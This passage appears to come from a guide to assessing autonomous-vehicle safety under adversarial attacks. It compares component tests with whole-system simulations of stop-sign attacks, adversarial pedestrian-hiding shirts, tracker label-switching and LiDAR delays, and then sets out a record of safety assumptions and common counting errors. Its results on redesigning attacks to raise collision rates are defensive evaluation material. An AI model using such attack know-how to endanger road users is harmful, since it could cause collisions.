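In that study's main tests, published attacks never made the simulated car run a stop sign, but redesigning them for the whole system raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. Further results show how much the outcome depends on the rest of the car.

One of the original attacks never succeeded at 35 mph when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware.AI's. The redesigned attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs with either tracker at either braking rate. The example car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, so passing a test on a dry road would not show that it is safe in the rain.

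Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. They redesigned it to work best at the distances where the car still has to decide whether to brake. The results for one detector, YOLOv5, were as follows.

| | Original shirt | Redesigned shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at 10 to 15 m | 17% | 62% |
| Misses at 15 to 20 m | 37% | 75% |
| Misses at 35 to 40 m | 92% | 64% |
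| Average over nine distance ranges | 53% | 56% |
| Collisions at 30 mph | 10% | 80% |

The average miss rate barely changed, but collisions rose from one run in ten to eight in ten. An assessor who saw only the averages would have rated the two shirts equally dangerous. Across three detectors and three speeds, the collision rate rose from 47% to 82%.

The 47% also shows that the reassuring result for stop signs doesn't extend to pedestrians. With the oldest detector, the original shirt led to a collision in every run at 30 mph. The detector's short range, rather than the shirt, may have caused some of these collisions, and the study lists no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes to compare them with. The simulated car had no LiDAR to check the camera, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

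The method behind these figures is worth copying, but it would be better to replay the recorded sequence of hits and misses than to drop detections at random. Replaying the sequence preserves the long runs of misses that are hardest for a tracker to bridge.

Component tests can also make an attack look harmless. Zhang, Luo and colleagues simulated an attack that switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" while the detector kept finding it. A test that counted missed objects would have recorded none, but after half a second the tracker had discarded the car's track, and the new one was too short for the prediction module to use.

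In another trial, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data caused the fused detector to miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. An accuracy test on single LiDAR scans would not reveal this failure, because each scan is correct but arrives too late. The trials were demonstrations on recorded drives, so they show that the errors can spread but not how often they do.

Small errors can also grow along the chain. In the attack on shared data by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, a shift of half a metre per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which the prediction network amplified to 3 to 5 m.

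A simplified test system can also exaggerate the danger. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo uses its neural prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and that it may make no prediction for an object that hardly moves. They conclude that the attack that placed cardboard beside a parked car to make the car seem to pull out would fail against Apollo, because Apollo wouldn't predict any path for the car. A maker should test its production software, including the smoothing and special cases that research versions leave out.

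### Recording the assumptions

Each claim in the allocation depends on assumptions that a later change could break. The maker should record them with their evidence and the changes that would void them. For the example car, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Changes that void it |
|---|---|---|
| Under the camera attack, the LiDAR misses at most 2% of pedestrians | Track tests with the strongest coats, from 40 m to 20.7 m | A new LiDAR or LiDAR network, or a coat material that absorbs infrared light |
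| Each sensor can trigger braking without the others | Tests with the other two channels switched off | A fusion update that requires confirmation or merges the sensors' data |
| The LiDAR and radar report false people no more often when a projection fools the camera | Counts of coinciding false reports in at least several hundred runs | A new projection method, a changed detection threshold or a shared error in calibration |
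| The three sensors' timestamps are correct | Tests with the shared clock deliberately shifted | A new time source, or a demonstrated attack on the existing one |
| The car can brake at 7 m/s² | Brake tests on dry roads | Rain, worn tyres or a heavier load |

The second row deserves particular attention because Khan and colleagues warn that the software reconciling conflicting sensors becomes a new dependency that attackers can target.

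The record should also state where an assumption holds, as the steering rule in TCP illustrates. Wong and colleagues found that the rule by itself makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in one simulated town. A maker could claim credit for the rule only in those places. The researchers also assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the satellite position. If the maker later adds satellite spoofing to the attack set, it has to test the rule again before claiming any credit.

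The engineers should check the record before each software release. For example, if they replace the camera network with one that misses fewer pedestrians in ordinary driving, the any-sensor rule has no valid bound for the LiDAR attack until they measure the new network's miss rate under that attack. The camera's 2% miss rate came from the old network.

### Common errors

An allocation can look adequate because it counts the same safeguard twice. Suppose an engineer adds the tracker to the example as a fourth safeguard that fails half the time. The failure rate under the joint attack stays at 9%, because no sensor ever detects the pedestrian in those encounters and the tracker has no detections to work from. But if the engineer treats the tracker's failures as independent, the calculated rate is 4.5%, just inside the limit. Counting a second network that uses the same camera image can cause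 a similar error.

Engineers also give credit to safeguards that nobody has tested under the attack in question. The radar's 10% miss rate in the example comes from attacks on the other sensors. Using it for the joint attack would give a failure rate of 3%, a third of the true rate, because the object in that attack also deflects radar waves. Until the engineers measure the radar under the joint attack, they should assume that it misses every pedestrian, which gives a failure rate of 30%.

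A maker may be tempted to reduce either false braking or missed pedestrians at the expense of the other. For example, after complaints about false braking, it might require two sensors to agree and report the fall from 72% to 4.2% without repeating the tests for missed pedestrians. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the results of both tests from the same software version, with the same thresholds and braking rule.
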